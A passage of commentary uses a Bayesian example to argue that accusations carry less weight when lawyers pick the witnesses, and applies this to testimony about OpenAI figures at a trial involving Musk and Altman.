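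Testimony is also weaker evidence when lawyers choose the witnesses. Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure that an executive is honest, and that one former colleague in ten would call an honest executive a liar, while six in ten would say it of a dishonest one. If a colleague picked at random calls him a liar, the reader's confidence should fall to 28 percent. But if an opponent's lawyers can search through 20 colleagues, they will find at least one accuser about 88 percent of the time even when the executive is honest, so the reader should still be about 67 percent sure. The number of accusers would be more useful if anyone knew how many people the lawyers had considered. Without that, first-hand detail and documents are better evidence, so Murati's account of the safety review counts for more than the total of eight.

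The public also learned much more from the trial about Musk and Altman than about their competitors. Nobody has questioned Amodei under oath about why he left OpenAI, or Hassabis about how Google decides when a model is safe to release. Any better reputation they have may be deserved, but it has not been tested in the same way.
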